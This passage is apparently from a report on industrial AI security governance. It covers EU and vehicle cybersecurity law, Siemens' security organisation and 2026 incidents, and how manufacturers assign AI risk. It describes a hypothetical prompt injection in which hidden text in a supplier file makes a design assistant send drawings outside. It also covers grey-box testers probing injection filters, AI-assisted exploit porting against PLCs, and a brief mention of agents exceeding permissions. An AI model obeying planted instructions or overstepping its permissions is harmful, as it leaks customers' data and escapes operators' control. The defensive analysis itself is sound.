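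The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its essential requirements or reporting duties. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €50 million. The AI Act's fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, but they don't apply to the robot cell, because the provision on fines is not among those that still cover machinery. Once the AI requirements are part of the Machinery Regulation, the penalty for ignoring them will depend on the country.

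Before selling the cell, the manufacturer issues an EU declaration of conformity. If several EU laws require one, a single declaration covers them all. From December 2027, one signature will therefore stand for both the machine's safety and its cybersecurity. The form asks for the signatory's name and function, but the law leaves the company to decide who signs on its behalf, such as a managing director or the head of engineering. Responsibility for compliance lies with the company as manufacturer. (The NIS2 directive separately places cybersecurity duties on the boards of many companies.)

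The chief security officer does not have to sign, although that officer's staff supply much of the evidence. A sensible company would require written approval from product security, functional safety and the team that trained the model before anyone signs. It also needs to decide who can stop deliveries if a new attack appears afterwards. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine doesn't comply must take corrective action immediately, without waiting for its departments to agree on whether the fault is in the model or the software.

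### Why a car follows different rules

The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles, and the Cyber Resilience Act excludes those covered by the EU's rules on vehicle type approval. A supplier could therefore sell the same people-detecting camera to a maker of factory trucks and to a carmaker, and different laws would apply to the two products.

For cars, the main cybersecurity law is UN Regulation 155, which the EU made mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. An approval authority first checks the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding and handling risks from development until after production. If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then checks how the manufacturer has applied these processes to each vehicle type. The manufacturer can't sell a vehicle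 type that the authority hasn't approved, whereas a machine maker can often declare compliance itself.

The carmaker must also monitor attacks on its vehicles, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year. A manufacturer subject to these rules could not stop considering the 35 mph sign that older Teslas misread just because it had changed camera suppliers. But the regulation sets no minimum number of years for updates, so it doesn't guarantee that an old car will get a new trained model. Its annex of threats covers areas such as servers, communication channels and software updates but has no entry for stickers on road signs, so the manufacturer has to identify that risk in its own assessment.

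The 2026 amendment put machinery in much the same position as vehicles, which have been in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I from the start. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new AI rules for vehicles, but it has no deadline for doing so, whereas for machinery it has until August 2028.

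## Siemens: how one large manufacturer organises AI security

European law holds the manufacturer responsible for its machines but lets the company decide who approves a product and who can stop it. Siemens, the German maker of S7 controllers and the TIA Portal engineering software, describes its arrangements on several public pages. In 2026, a campaign against its controllers and an exploited flaw in its installation software tested part of that organisation.

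### Who reports to whom

According to Siemens' *Cybersecurity Governance*, the Managing Board created a central function to govern cybersecurity. Natalia Oropeza, formerly CISO at Volkswagen, leads it as Global Chief Cybersecurity Officer, and Siemens still listed her in that post in June 2026. She is responsible for the security of the company's own infrastructure and its products, and for the security services it offers customers, so product security is not assigned to a separate part of the company.

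Oropeza reports directly to the Managing Board member responsible for cybersecurity, currently Cedrik Neike. She also reports to the whole Managing Board every quarter and to the Supervisory Board once a year. About 1,300 cybersecurity experts work in the central department, the businesses and the countries where Siemens operates. Rainer Zahner heads the governance and risk management department, which helps the businesses protect their data, plants and products.

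Oropeza chairs a Cybersecurity Board that sets requirements and recommendations for the group. Each business unit's chief cybersecurity officer sits on it, and Neike is a permanent member. He is also chief executive of Digital Industries, the division that sells automation products, so he can order a product team to fix something without first persuading another executive. But if Oropeza wants to withdraw a profitable function from one of those products, the executive she reports to would lose the sales. Her regular reports to the two boards let her raise the matter without going through him.

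Siemens' *Cybersecurity governance* page covers the subsidiary Siemens Industry Software. The subsidiary's CISO reports both to its chief executive and through Oropeza, which again gives the security side a second reporting line if the business side disagrees. Each product line has a product and solution security officer, who monitors whether developers apply the group's binding security requirements. Developers carry out a threat and risk analysis, and the subsidiary verifies the security controls at major quality gates. A team that can't meet a requirement can ask for a temporary exception.

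Neither page names anyone responsible for AI risk. The subsidiary lists mandatory security training for its product security officers and cloud-security training for developers, but mentions none that covers trained models. The pages also don't state whether a security officer can stop a release alone. A failed quality gate presumably holds a product back, but an exception might let it through, so it matters who approves exceptions.

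### The path of an AI flaw

Suppose one of the subsidiary's design programs has an assistant that reads part files from suppliers. A researcher finds that hidden text in such a file makes the assistant send drawings to an outside address, which is a prompt injection. Siemens has a four-step process for reported vulnerabilities that makes no distinction between trained models and other software, so the report would probably take this path:

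1. **Report.** The researcher writes to ProductCERT, the team that handles flaws in products. Siemens usually replies within one business day. It accepts anonymous reports, doesn't ask for a confidentiality agreement and also takes reports about products near the end of their life.
2. **Analysis.** ProductCERT tries to reproduce the attack. It has to try many times, because a language model's responses vary.
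3. **Handling.** ProductCERT works on a fix with the developers responsible and may send the researcher an early version to check. If another company supplies the language model, Siemens also needs that company's help or has to restrict what the assistant can do.
4. **Disclosure.** Siemens distributes the fix and notifies customers directly or publishes an advisory. An advisory usually lists the affected versions, a severity score and any workarounds.

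The product line's security officer would probably check whether the fix meets Siemens' requirements. If the developers wanted to leave the assistant running for months without the fix, the officer could take the matter to the subsidiary's CISO, who could take it to Oropeza. It could then go to the Cybersecurity Board, and to the Managing Board if the risk were large enough.

The last step may not cover flaws in AI that runs in the cloud. Siemens publishes advisories for validated vulnerabilities that require customers to install an update or take some other action. If Siemens repairs the assistant in its own cloud service, customers have nothing to install, and the company may not publish an advisory. Customers whose drawings had already leaked would then find out only through a direct notification.

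Some of Siemens' AI products already go through this process. AhnLab's *Siemens Product Family June 2026 Routine Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists the AI Lightweight Inference Server, which runs trained models, among the products that received security updates that month. It describes flaws for the group as a whole, including a memory error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and a weakness in how a network program stores passwords. Both are ordinary software flaws that can be patched. ProductCERT would find it harder to classify a report that a sticker on a workpiece misleads an inspection model, because it would first have to decide whether that is a vulnerability or a limit of the product's accuracy.

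### What Oropeza says about AI

In Help Net Security's interview *AI-driven threats are heading straight for the factory floor*, Oropeza says Siemens has built AI threat models into its OT environments. A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, how, and with what result. Her two examples of threats are malware that uses AI to adapt and AI-assisted social engineering (tricking employees).

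Both of these come from attackers who use AI, and they could happen in a plant with no trained models. Later in the interview, Oropeza also names poisoning and evasion. A useful threat model for a plant would connect such an attack to a particular machine. For instance, it would describe what happens to a furnace if someone shifts the readings that its temperature model learns from. Oropeza does not go into this much detail.

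When the interviewer asked about attacks that unfold in milliseconds, Oropeza proposed adaptive defences, layers of protection, human oversight and close cooperation between security and operations staff. These measures are reasonable, but no person can react in milliseconds, so a plant still needs fixed limits in the controller.

She argues that developers learn to build systems and seldom ask how someone could break them. Siemens therefore uses what she calls a "grey box strategy", in which testers deliberately limit their knowledge of a system to its basic architecture. With only this rough plan, they have to look for a way in, as an outsider would, whereas someone who knows the code well sees what it is supposed to do.

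For example, a tester might know that an engineering assistant reads uploaded manuals and has a tool for editing drive settings, but not how its filters work. The tester would try hidden text, misleading tables and comments in code until one got past the filters. This can uncover assumptions that the developers no longer notice.

Grey-box testing alone is less suitable for a trained model, because a determined attacker may know much more than the basic architecture. In the *Baiting AI* experiments, detectors caught some of a partly informed attacker's activity but almost none of the activity of a fully informed attacker. Siemens should also let some testers see the model and its training data, since a buyer can take a product apart and an insider may already have the files.

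Siemens also runs penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with permission. According to Oropeza, these have covered simple chatbots, the larger language-model platform Siemens GPT and the Industrial Copilot for Engineering, which drafts controller code. She gives no results and doesn't say how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, whether a hidden instruction ever changed a program, or what Siemens fixed.

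| Claim | What supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Oropeza reports to both boards | Siemens' governance page | Whether she has ever stopped a product |
| Product lines have security officers | The software subsidiary's page | Whether they can test trained models |
| ProductCERT handles reported flaws | A published process and dated advisories | How it treats a misled model |
| AI threat models cover the plants | Oropeza's statement | Which plants, models and attacks |
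| Grey-box testing finds flaws early | Oropeza's statement | How many it finds, and how many it misses |
| Testers have attacked Siemens GPT and the Copilot | Oropeza's statement | All results |

A manufacturer has good reasons not to publish the details of a successful attack on a product that customers still use. But it could publish aggregate figures, such as the share of injection attempts that succeeded before and after a fix. Bosch's AIShield has a commercial interest, but its sample reports at least include figures.

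Oropeza expects buyers to demand certificates for industrial AI, much as they already do for functional safety. She cites the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The AI Act is now a weaker example for machines because lawmakers moved most of its machinery rules elsewhere in July 2026. A buyer could learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that the supplier has an orderly process for managing AI, but not how often a particular camera fails to detect a person.

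### What to keep in-house and what to learn

When asked to pick one capability that industrial companies should build internally over the next five years, Oropeza chooses incident response and rapid recovery for OT. She argues that in-house staff know how a plant's IT and OT fit together and can act without waiting for a contractor. Keeping the work in-house also keeps sensitive operating data inside the company. The same staff can later look for the cause and change the design, so the company learns from the incident.

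The argument is strongest for the first hour, when someone has to decide whether to disconnect a controller, switch to manual operation or let a batch finish. An outsider who has never seen the plant may choose badly. If the plant uses trained models, the team also needs a trusted copy of each model and its training data. If an intruder has poisoned an anomaly detector over several months, last week's backup will contain the poisoned version.

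Few small companies could follow this advice in full. Keeping one specialist on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 35 hours each, before holidays and illness. An outside firm also sees attacks at many plants, whereas an internal team may go years without a serious one. A small waterworks could train its own operators to isolate equipment and restore backups, and pay a contractor to investigate afterwards. Siemens itself sells industrial security services to customers who need outside help.

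Oropeza also says that many chief information security officers still think mainly of network break-ins, ransomware and stolen passwords. She argues that they are "flying blind" if they don't understand how attackers craft inputs to mislead a model or put a backdoor in it, and how to check a defence against these attacks. In her view, they should also work with development and operations teams from the start, and with suppliers, regulators and competitors.

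She is right that a security chief needs to understand these attacks well enough to question the people who train the models. When a product team claims that its camera is robust, the security chief should ask what changes it can withstand, how large they can be and under what lighting. But older security knowledge is still just as valuable. Unitree's robots failed because of a shared key and unchecked text fields, and the 2026 attacks on Siemens' customers also exploited exposed controllers, missing passwords and trusted software.

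### AI-generated scripts against S7 controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were preparing to disrupt plants that use Siemens controllers. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists five controller families, from the S7-200 to the S7-1500, including safety controllers in the latest series. The targets are mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

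The attackers look for controllers that are reachable from the internet or poorly protected. They then use AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, that can read and change a controller's data and program. The agencies think the attackers are probably still studying their targets and refining the scripts to cause disruption later. They describe possible effects ranging from spoiled products to disabled safety interlocks, but report no such attack so far.

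The attackers use AI to write working tools in less time and with less expertise. The agencies call this reduction dramatic but do not measure it. The August advisory does not identify the attackers, though TechInformed points out that an April advisory attributed attacks on controllers from other makers, including Rockwell Automation, to Iranian-affiliated actors.

Siemens responded with a bulletin to customers. According to the bulletin, US agencies first flagged S7 controllers as potential targets on 7 April, named the S7-1200 specifically on 28 July and devoted an advisory to the series on 19 August. Siemens advises customers to update their devices, disconnect them from inadequately protected networks and use strong passwords. It calls the danger a "potential active threat", which is milder than the agencies' statement that this is "not a theoretical risk".

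Even a well-run ProductCERT can only partly protect customers from these attacks. The attackers use known vulnerabilities, for which customers may already have patches, and weak settings, which patches don't fix. Siemens can't set a password on a customer's controller or move it behind a firewall. The agencies add that some owners don't know their systems are exposed, because a contractor set up the remote access.

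Siemens has more influence over the controllers it has yet to sell. It credits Neike with making "security by default" a basic element of its products, but the attackers in this campaign exploit controllers with default authentication settings or almost no authentication. Many of these may be older models. A new controller could block network connections until an engineer sets a password, though this would annoy engineers who configure dozens a day. Siemens could also use the same public scanning services as the attackers to find exposed controllers, and try to alert the owners through distributors and internet providers.

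The agencies recommend that plants look for connections to a controller from any computer other than an approved engineering workstation, and compare changes in the controller with their work orders. Neither measure requires recognising AI-generated code. The second can catch even a script that imitates a monitoring tool well, because its changes usually won't match a work order.

### The Software Center flaw

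A flaw in Siemens Software Center, the program customers use to download, install and manage Siemens software, is a better test of how fast Siemens can repair its own mistakes than the S7 campaign. The campaign depends so much on customers that it shows little about Siemens's own speed.

Version 3.5.8.7 of Software Center loaded DLLs, the helper files that Windows programs use, from its own folder without checking them. Attackers took a genuine copy of the program, with Siemens' valid signature, and put their own files next to it. They distributed this package outside Siemens' official channels using a trick called ClickFix, in which a web page persuades visitors to run a command, for example as part of a false "I am not a robot" check. When the program started, it loaded the attackers' code.

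| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October | The security company Forescout identifies Romulus, the platform behind the campaign |
| 15 October | Siemens publishes its advisory and rates the flaw 8.4 out of 10 |
| 17 October | Siemens updates the advisory to state that version 4.0.9.8 fixes the flaw |
| 19 October | Siemens warns customers that attackers are exploiting the flaw |
| 20 October | CISA adds it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |

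Most of these dates come from Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit Siemens Software Center flaw in active ClickFix malware campaign*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Siemens Customers Targeted by ClickFix Attackers Exploiting DLL* gives the date Romulus was discovered, and stack.watch records the CISA listing.

Siemens therefore announced a fix two days after the advisory and publicly warned of attacks four days after it, which is fast. Existing installations update themselves the next time they start. But these dates do not show how long the developers needed, because the public timeline begins with the advisory rather than the day Jose Oregon of Huntress Labs reported the flaw. The attackers had also chosen what was then the latest version, so they had probably prepared the campaign before customers could get the fix.

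Updating doesn't solve the whole problem either, because the attackers bring their own copy of the old version and can infect a computer that never had Software Center. Siemens' signature on that copy is genuine but does not cover the files that the attackers put beside it. Siemens therefore advises security teams to look for the suspicious folder and behaviour instead of the program's fingerprint. The company says in its *News* that, to its knowledge, nobody breached a Siemens system, product or update channel.

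Earlier versions of Software Center had the same kind of weakness. In August 2023, Siemens' *SSA-188491* (2023) told customers to install version 3.0 because an attacker could place a malicious DLL where the program would load it. In November 2025, Siemens' *SSA-365596* (2025) announced a fix for another such flaw in version 3.5. Eleven months later, a version from the 3.5 series again had this kind of flaw.

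Siemens published an advisory and a fix for each of the three flaws, which may have been in different parts of the program. But the repetition suggests that the company fixed individual cases without checking every place where Software Center loads a file. Oropeza names root-cause analysis as a benefit of an in-house team, and Siemens has quality gates for verifying security controls. A gate that put a harmless test DLL in each of the program's folders would probably have caught the third flaw.

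How quickly Siemens responds to a vulnerability report depends on ProductCERT, which receives the report and coordinates the response, while the developers and the product line's security officer have to keep the same mistake out of the next version. This division would matter even more for an AI product, because if retraining fixed one way of misleading the model, someone would have to test every later version against the same attack.

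### A cheaper exploit and a slow patch

Forescout also tested whether AI can help with a harder task than the scripts in the S7 campaign. Its researchers wanted to transfer an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, from one controller made by WAGO to another WAGO model. They had no source code for the target.

The exploit worked. Forescout reports that the final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI model fees. Those figures cover one exploit for one controller and exclude the earlier stages. The researchers also had to guide the model out of dead ends, supply technical details and correct its mistakes, so an amateur could not have repeated the experiment just by paying the same fees. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* adds that several early attempts failed. But once the exploit worked, the AI wrote several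 usable follow-up programs within minutes.

Paganini (2026) reports in *$536 and 8 Hours* that a later attempt to extend the attack permanently destroyed the controller. That would be a failure for an intruder who wants to stay hidden, but it might be acceptable to one who wants to stop a production line.

The flaw dates from 2021 and is in Nucleus, a small operating system for embedded devices. WAGO's *VDE-2021-050* (2021) calls Nucleus an essential component of several of the company's controllers and refers readers to Siemens' advisory. When several products share a component, an attacker with an exploit for one has already done some of the work needed to attack the others. Adapting the exploit to each controller used to require scarce specialists, which gave some protection to owners of less common models. If ten more adaptations each cost as much as Forescout's final stage, the AI model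 fees would total less than $5,400, not counting the specialists' time.

This makes slow patching more dangerous, and a recent case suggests how much time there is to patch. AhnLab's *Siemens Product Family* (2026) dates a security update for the SIMATIC IoT2050, a small industrial computer, to 11 August. The update addressed a flaw in the programming tool Node-RED that had the maximum severity score of 10. On 30 October, 80 days later, a decoy run by the security company VulnCheck recorded an attack that exploited the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (2026). The attacker was scanning the internet for any exposed copy of Node-RED, not for Siemens devices in particular. There is no evidence that AI was involved.

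Suppose a plant installs updates every *T* days, and attacks begin *t* days after a fix appears. If the fix is equally likely to appear at any point in the plant's cycle, the probability that the plant has installed it in time is *t*/*T*, up to 100%.

| Attacks begin after | Monthly updates | Quarterly updates | Yearly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 100% | 88% | 22% |
| 40 days | 100% | 44% | 11% |
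| 7 days | 23% | 8% | 2% |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes a plant can test every fix before its next planned stop. Even so, a plant that updates once a year would have been late in almost four out of five cases like the IoT2050. If AI shortened the interval from 80 days to a week, quarterly updates would hardly help either.

Most plants can't update their controllers every week, so they need protection they can apply without waiting for a planned shutdown. Many plants can immediately take a controller off the internet or switch off an unused service, and doing so would have prevented the attacks on exposed copies of Node-RED. Forescout also recommends reducing exposure, along with rehearsing the response to AI-assisted attacks.

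Manufacturers can shorten their part of the delay by quickly finding out which of their products contain a flawed component. In April 2026, after a trial that included Siemens, a scheme began that lets suppliers add their own information to public vulnerability records for other companies' components. Customers can then look up whether a flaw in a shared library affects their Siemens product. Siemens could also have its testers use AI to check whether an old exploit works on its other controllers before an attacker does. Forescout's experience suggests that testers should expect wrong answers and use only controllers they will not need afterwards.

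### The Charter of Trust

Some manufacturers also cooperate on security because they use the same components and face the same attackers. Siemens is a founding member of the Charter of Trust, a non-profit alliance of companies that began at the Munich Security Conference in 2018. Its members exchange experience and good practice and talk to governments. According to Siemens' governance page, Oropeza is the alliance's chairwoman. Sumit Chanda of the IT company Atos is a co-chair.

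On 27 October 2026, the alliance and Siemens met officials from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Energy in Washington. According to Siemens' announcement, *Siemens and the Charter of Trust bring government and industry leaders together* (Design & Reuse), the participants discussed sharing information about new vulnerabilities faster and defending critical infrastructure together. The announcement lists closer ties with the US government and ideas for further cooperation as results, but no deadlines or duties for members.

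An alliance of this kind could agree on AI security measures that no member can achieve alone. Its members could treat a reliable way of misleading a model as a vulnerability and publish advisories about it, or warn one another when a public model that several of them use turns out to have a backdoor. They could also ask their common suppliers the same questions about training data, since suppliers can more easily refuse a single customer. The October announcement contains no such commitment and mentions AI only in describing Siemens' business.

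## Who holds responsibility for AI risk at other manufacturers

At Siemens, one executive is responsible for the security of both the company's own systems and its products. Other large manufacturers divide this work differently, and their public documents rarely name anyone responsible for AI. Companies listed in the United States are the easiest to compare because they must describe their cybersecurity governance every year.

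### What US companies have to disclose

Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, has required listed companies to include a cybersecurity section, item 1C, in their annual report (form 10-K). In it, they describe how they manage material cybersecurity risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They also name any board committee that oversees these risks, and give the positions and expertise of the managers responsible for them. If a company decides that an incident is material, it normally has four business days to report it.

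The rule covers unauthorised events in information systems that the company owns or uses. It probably doesn't cover a sticker that misleads the camera in a customer's car, or a model that fails without an attacker. A manufacturer can therefore comply without mentioning AI or the security of its products. It also doesn't have to say who the security chief reports to, though some companies do.

### Four manufacturers compared

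The table compares General Motors (cars), John Deere (tractors), Honeywell (automation and aerospace equipment) and Rockwell Automation (controllers). It draws mainly on item 1C of their reports for 2025.

| Company | Security chief reports to | Board oversight | Product security | Named for AI in item 1C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | The board's Risk and Cybersecurity Committee | Risk and Cybersecurity Committee | Included in the committee's charter | Nobody |
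| John Deere | Chief information officer (CIO) | Audit Review Committee and full board | The committee receives periodic updates | Nobody |
| Honeywell | Not stated; the CISO reports to the chief security officer | Audit Committee, which reports to the full board | Included in the committee's oversight | Nobody |
| Rockwell Automation | CIO | Full board and Audit Committee | Included in the CISO's work | Nobody |

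The security chief at General Motors has the most direct formal route to the board. Under General Motors' *Risk and Cybersecurity Committee Charter* (2025), the chief cybersecurity officer submits the whole security programme, including the yearly funding plan, to the committee for approval. The committee has at least three independent directors and holds private sessions with the executives who manage risk and cybersecurity. This gives the security chief some protection if the head of a vehicle programme wants to save money on testing, but the protection is limited because the chief executive chooses the risk and cybersecurity executives and can direct their work. The annual report uses the title CISO, and it is unclear from either document whether the two titles belong to one person.

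At John Deere, the CISO or the security team presents trends and figures to the Audit Review Committee every quarter. But the CISO reports to the CIO, who in 2025 was Raj Kalathur. Kalathur was also president of John Deere Financial, the company's financing business, and John Deere (2025) announced in December that he would retire from both jobs at the end of January 2026. A CISO whose boss also runs a financing business may get little of the boss's time for a dispute about a tractor's camera.

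Honeywell has both a chief security officer and a CISO. The chief security officer has worked in product security and leads a council that includes senior executives. He briefs the Audit Committee at least twice a year and the full board once. The CISO, one level below, runs a team that defends the company's infrastructure. Honeywell says its information security organisation has more than 300 people. This description predates the planned separation of the aerospace business, for which Honeywell (2026) set a record date of 15 June 2026. The two companies may since have divided the work.

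*ROCKWELL AUTOMATION, INC 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (Board Cybersecurity, 2025) reproduces Rockwell's Item 1C in full. The CISO's team protects the company's products as well as its systems and data. An Enterprise Security Council of senior business leaders oversees both company and product security, including standards and the escalation of risks. A flaw that a customer reports in a Rockwell controller should therefore reach people with authority over the product, if someone escalates it.

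### What the filings leave out

None of the four companies mentions AI in item 1C, but they may still have put someone in charge of it. In a separate climate report, Rockwell Automation (2025) states that the board's Technology Committee helps oversee AI, information security, and the security of products and services. Rockwell's item 1C doesn't mention this committee, so an investor who read only that item would wrongly conclude that the board had assigned AI to nobody. However, a board committee supervises managers and meets only a few times a year, so it can't decide at short notice whether to withdraw a faulty model. Rockwell names no executive who would make that decision.

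Companies also treat AI as a business risk without naming anyone responsible for it. In a November 2025 news release, John Deere (2025) listed the use of AI in its business processes among the factors that could affect its results, and listed cyberattacks on its products separately. Manipulated camera input on a driverless tractor would involve both AI and product security, and two departments could easily each leave the case to the other.

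All four companies report that cybersecurity incidents have had no material effect on them. This helps investors assess past losses, but a company whose cameras are easy to mislead could truthfully report the same. The reports contain no test results for trained models, and they omit whether a security chief can stop a product from shipping, who approves exceptions, and who pays for retraining. A large customer would learn more by asking the companies these questions.

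Schneider Electric and Bosch do not file Form 10-K, so their disclosures are harder to compare with those of the four US companies. Schneider, a French maker of electrical and automation equipment, is unusual in having had a named executive for AI since 2021, when it appointed Philippe Rambach as its first chief AI officer. His job was to expand the use of AI within the company and in what it offers customers. Bosch published a code of ethics for AI in 2020, which requires people to keep control over decisions AI makes about humans. The code gives developers a rule to follow, but someone still needs the authority to delay a product that breaks it.

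### A machinery supplier and a smaller manufacturer

Andreas Gaetje is CISO of Körber, a German supplier of machines and software to factories. He told Infosecurity Magazine that Körber had set up its first product security incident response team.

Gaetje is proudest of moving all of Körber's development units, which used to build and deliver software in different ways, to one platform within six to nine months. His staff can now see everything that Körber develops and scan it for vulnerabilities. The same approach would help a security team keep track of trained models, but Gaetje doesn't claim that Körber uses it for this. He discusses AI mainly as a tool for detecting attacks.

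Some of Körber's customers have nobody to maintain connected machines, because they never needed them before. Körber can install updates on certain machines for these customers. This shortens the wait for a patch and would let a supplier replace a faulty AI model quickly. It also shifts some responsibility to the supplier, which must schedule the update, check that the machine still works and protect its remote access from intruders.

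Gaetje argues that attackers can exploit a flaw within minutes, so security software has to respond without waiting for people. An automatic response is reasonable for blocking a stolen office account. On a production line, however, disconnecting the wrong controller could itself cause damage, so a plant manager should agree in advance which devices the software may isolate. Gaetje also advises other security chiefs to be honest with the board about how well prepared the company is.

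Ejona Preci is group CISO of Lindal, a German manufacturer of aerosol packaging with plants around the world. She is responsible for IT security, OT security and compliance with laws and standards, and told Infosecurity Magazine in September 2026 that "on top of that now comes AI security". She spends part of her week with the company's leaders and part on incidents, vulnerabilities and the technical teams. She considers this mix typical of small and medium-sized companies, and warns that a CISO who spends the whole week on urgent problems never builds anything for the following years.

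Having one person cover IT, OT, compliance and AI avoids some of the gaps found in large companies. If an inspection camera begins to pass leaking valves, that person can investigate without first settling whether the problem belongs to IT, OT or AI. But the same person has to understand the camera, the network and the law, and may have no colleague who can check the conclusion. Splitting a 40-hour week evenly among the four areas leaves ten hours for each, and a single ransomware incident would use up all of that time.

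Preci compares the risk of acting with the risk of not acting, often with incomplete information. In the valve example, stopping the line reduces output, while leaving it running could send leaking cans to customers. A CISO can explain both risks, but the plant manager has a better idea of what an hour's stop costs. A smaller firm therefore needs a written rule on who makes the final decision, even if it has only one security specialist. Preci sits on the board of an AI security company, which probably keeps her well informed but gives her a stake in the subject.

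### Three ways to assign AI risk

Suppose a maker of driverless tractors learns that its camera model often fails to detect people in dark green rain gear. Even though no one has attacked the system, someone must decide whether to leave the tractors running, limit their speed or switch off the driverless function until a better model is ready.

If the chief security officer owns AI risk, a report of an AI flaw goes through the process the company already has for receiving flaws, judging their severity and warning customers. Security staff are used to asking how someone could exploit a weakness, and their chief usually has access to the board. The company also avoids arguing over whether the fault is in the model or in ordinary software. However, many AI failures involve no attacker, and a security team may have nobody who can judge training images or a tractor's stopping distance. The chief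 security officer would also be responsible for a machine that other people design and sell.

A chief AI officer probably has specialists who can find out why the model misses green clothing. The officer can order new training images and may know which other products use the same model. But the officer may know little about brakes or how farmers use the tractor, and may never have handled a security incident. How well this arrangement works depends largely on whether the officer has authority over products or only over the company's internal use of AI.

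A committee brings all these people together. General Motors has one for cybersecurity, with senior managers from nine areas that include product development, manufacturing and legal affairs, and a company could set up a similar one for AI. Members can point out effects that a single executive would miss, such as a contract that promises farmers a certain number of working hours. But committees are slow. Honeywell's Security Governance Council meets quarterly or as needed, and a committee overseeing the tractors would have to be able to meet the same day. In a group of nine, each member can also assume that somebody else will raise an awkward point.

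The consultancy Deloitte proposes a compromise in which each important use of AI has a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, with one person accountable for the result. The company decides in advance who may approve the system and who may pause it. The CISO defines the security controls and coordinates the departments, but is not responsible by default for everything that goes wrong. Deloitte also recommends rehearsing for incidents such as a compromised model or an agent that exceeds its permissions, and measuring how long it takes to revoke an agent's access.

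Deloitte sells advice on such arrangements and offers no figures on whether companies that adopt them have fewer incidents. No one else seems to have good figures either. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards organisation BSI, finds little evidence that any governance model consistently outperforms the others or best prevents failures. It also lists two further arrangements, in which an existing executive such as the CIO takes responsibility for AI or each business unit is responsible for its own.

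A manufacturer still has good reason to make one person accountable for each product. If someone later prints a pattern that makes the tractor overlook people, the failure becomes an evasion attack, but the same engineers have to retrain the same model and the company faces the same decision about the tractors. Dividing responsibility by whether there was an attacker would mean transferring the case halfway through. The head of the tractor business is the natural owner because that person controls the budget and the design. The security chief should contribute knowledge of the attack and, along with functional safety, have the right to pause the function, since the head of the business would lose sales by pausing it.

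### When one executive promotes and polices AI

The same problem is worse for a chief AI officer. According to BSI, companies typically create the role to drive AI strategy, speed up adoption and manage AI budgets. If the same executive also approves the safety and security of each model, they are checking their own work, and finding a fault may count against them.

The officer's bonus might depend, for example, on having 20 models in use by December, and a test in November might find a weakness in one of them. Fixing it would delay the model until spring and cost the company €200,000. Releasing the model unfixed would carry a 1% chance of an accident costing €50 million, an expected loss of €500,000, so the company should wait. But the officer would certainly lose the bonus by waiting, while the accident probably wouldn't happen, and if it did, it might be years later under a successor.

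This matters even if the officer is honest. Someone under pressure to release a model can easily decide that a test was unrealistic or that one more warning in the manual will be enough. The officer's staff know what their superior wants to hear and may stop looking for faults that would be unwelcome.

CIOs can face a similar conflict over ordinary security, because they run many of the systems that a CISO criticises. The reporting lines at John Deere and Rockwell therefore call for caution, although both companies also give the board its own view of security. Siemens has a related weakness, because the board member responsible for cybersecurity also heads the division that sells automation products.

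Giving the decision to someone who only polices AI creates the opposite bias. A security chief who is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for higher output has good reason to reject a new camera, even one that would prevent more injuries than it causes. The company can reduce both biases by having the chief AI officer build and promote the models while a team with its own budget and a different superior tests them against criteria fixed beforehand. If the chief executive decides to release a model that failed, the company records the decision and informs the board committee. Direct access to the committee, as at General Motors, makes it harder for managers to hide a failed test.

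### What the surveys measured

Surveys give a broader picture than examples from a handful of companies, but most of them cover business in general. *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI*, from Help Net Security, summarises Cisco's survey of industrial organisations. Lagonsin (2026) describes a survey by IANS and Artico Search in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*. Sutherland (2025) covers Acuvity's survey in *A Lack of AI Governance Leads to Additional Security Risks*. The table also includes surveys by BSI and Deloitte.

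| Sponsor | Who answered | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2026 | More than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries | 43% have limited or no IT/OT cooperation | Network and security equipment |
| IANS and Artico Search, 2026 | 113 CISOs | AI risk rated 3.7 out of 10 with mature AI security, 7.8 with low maturity | Advice to CISOs; recruitment |
| BSI, 2025 (published again in July 2026) | More than 850 business leaders in eight countries | 24% have an AI governance programme | Standards, training and certification |
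| Deloitte, 2026 | 662 senior technology leaders at large organisations | 49% have a CISO, up from 31% in 2023 | Consulting |
| Acuvity, 2025 | Number not given | CISOs rank fourth among those who lead AI security | AI security software |

In Acuvity's survey, CIOs lead AI security at 29% of organisations, chief data officers at 17%, infrastructure teams at 15% and CISOs at 14.5%. The CIOs' lead is probably real, but the order of the other three means little. Only 2.5 percentage points separate second place from fourth, and with 1,000 respondents a gap of up to about 3.5 points could be due to chance. The question also covered only AI security, not the risk that a model fails by itself.

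The 113 CISOs in the IANS survey rated their own risk from AI, so the finding that risk was half as high with a mature security programme reflects how exposed they feel. A CISO who has built a programme may feel safer because it works, or because of the effort that went into it. A company with few AI systems could also find it easier to reach maturity, in which case its low risk would come from having less to protect.

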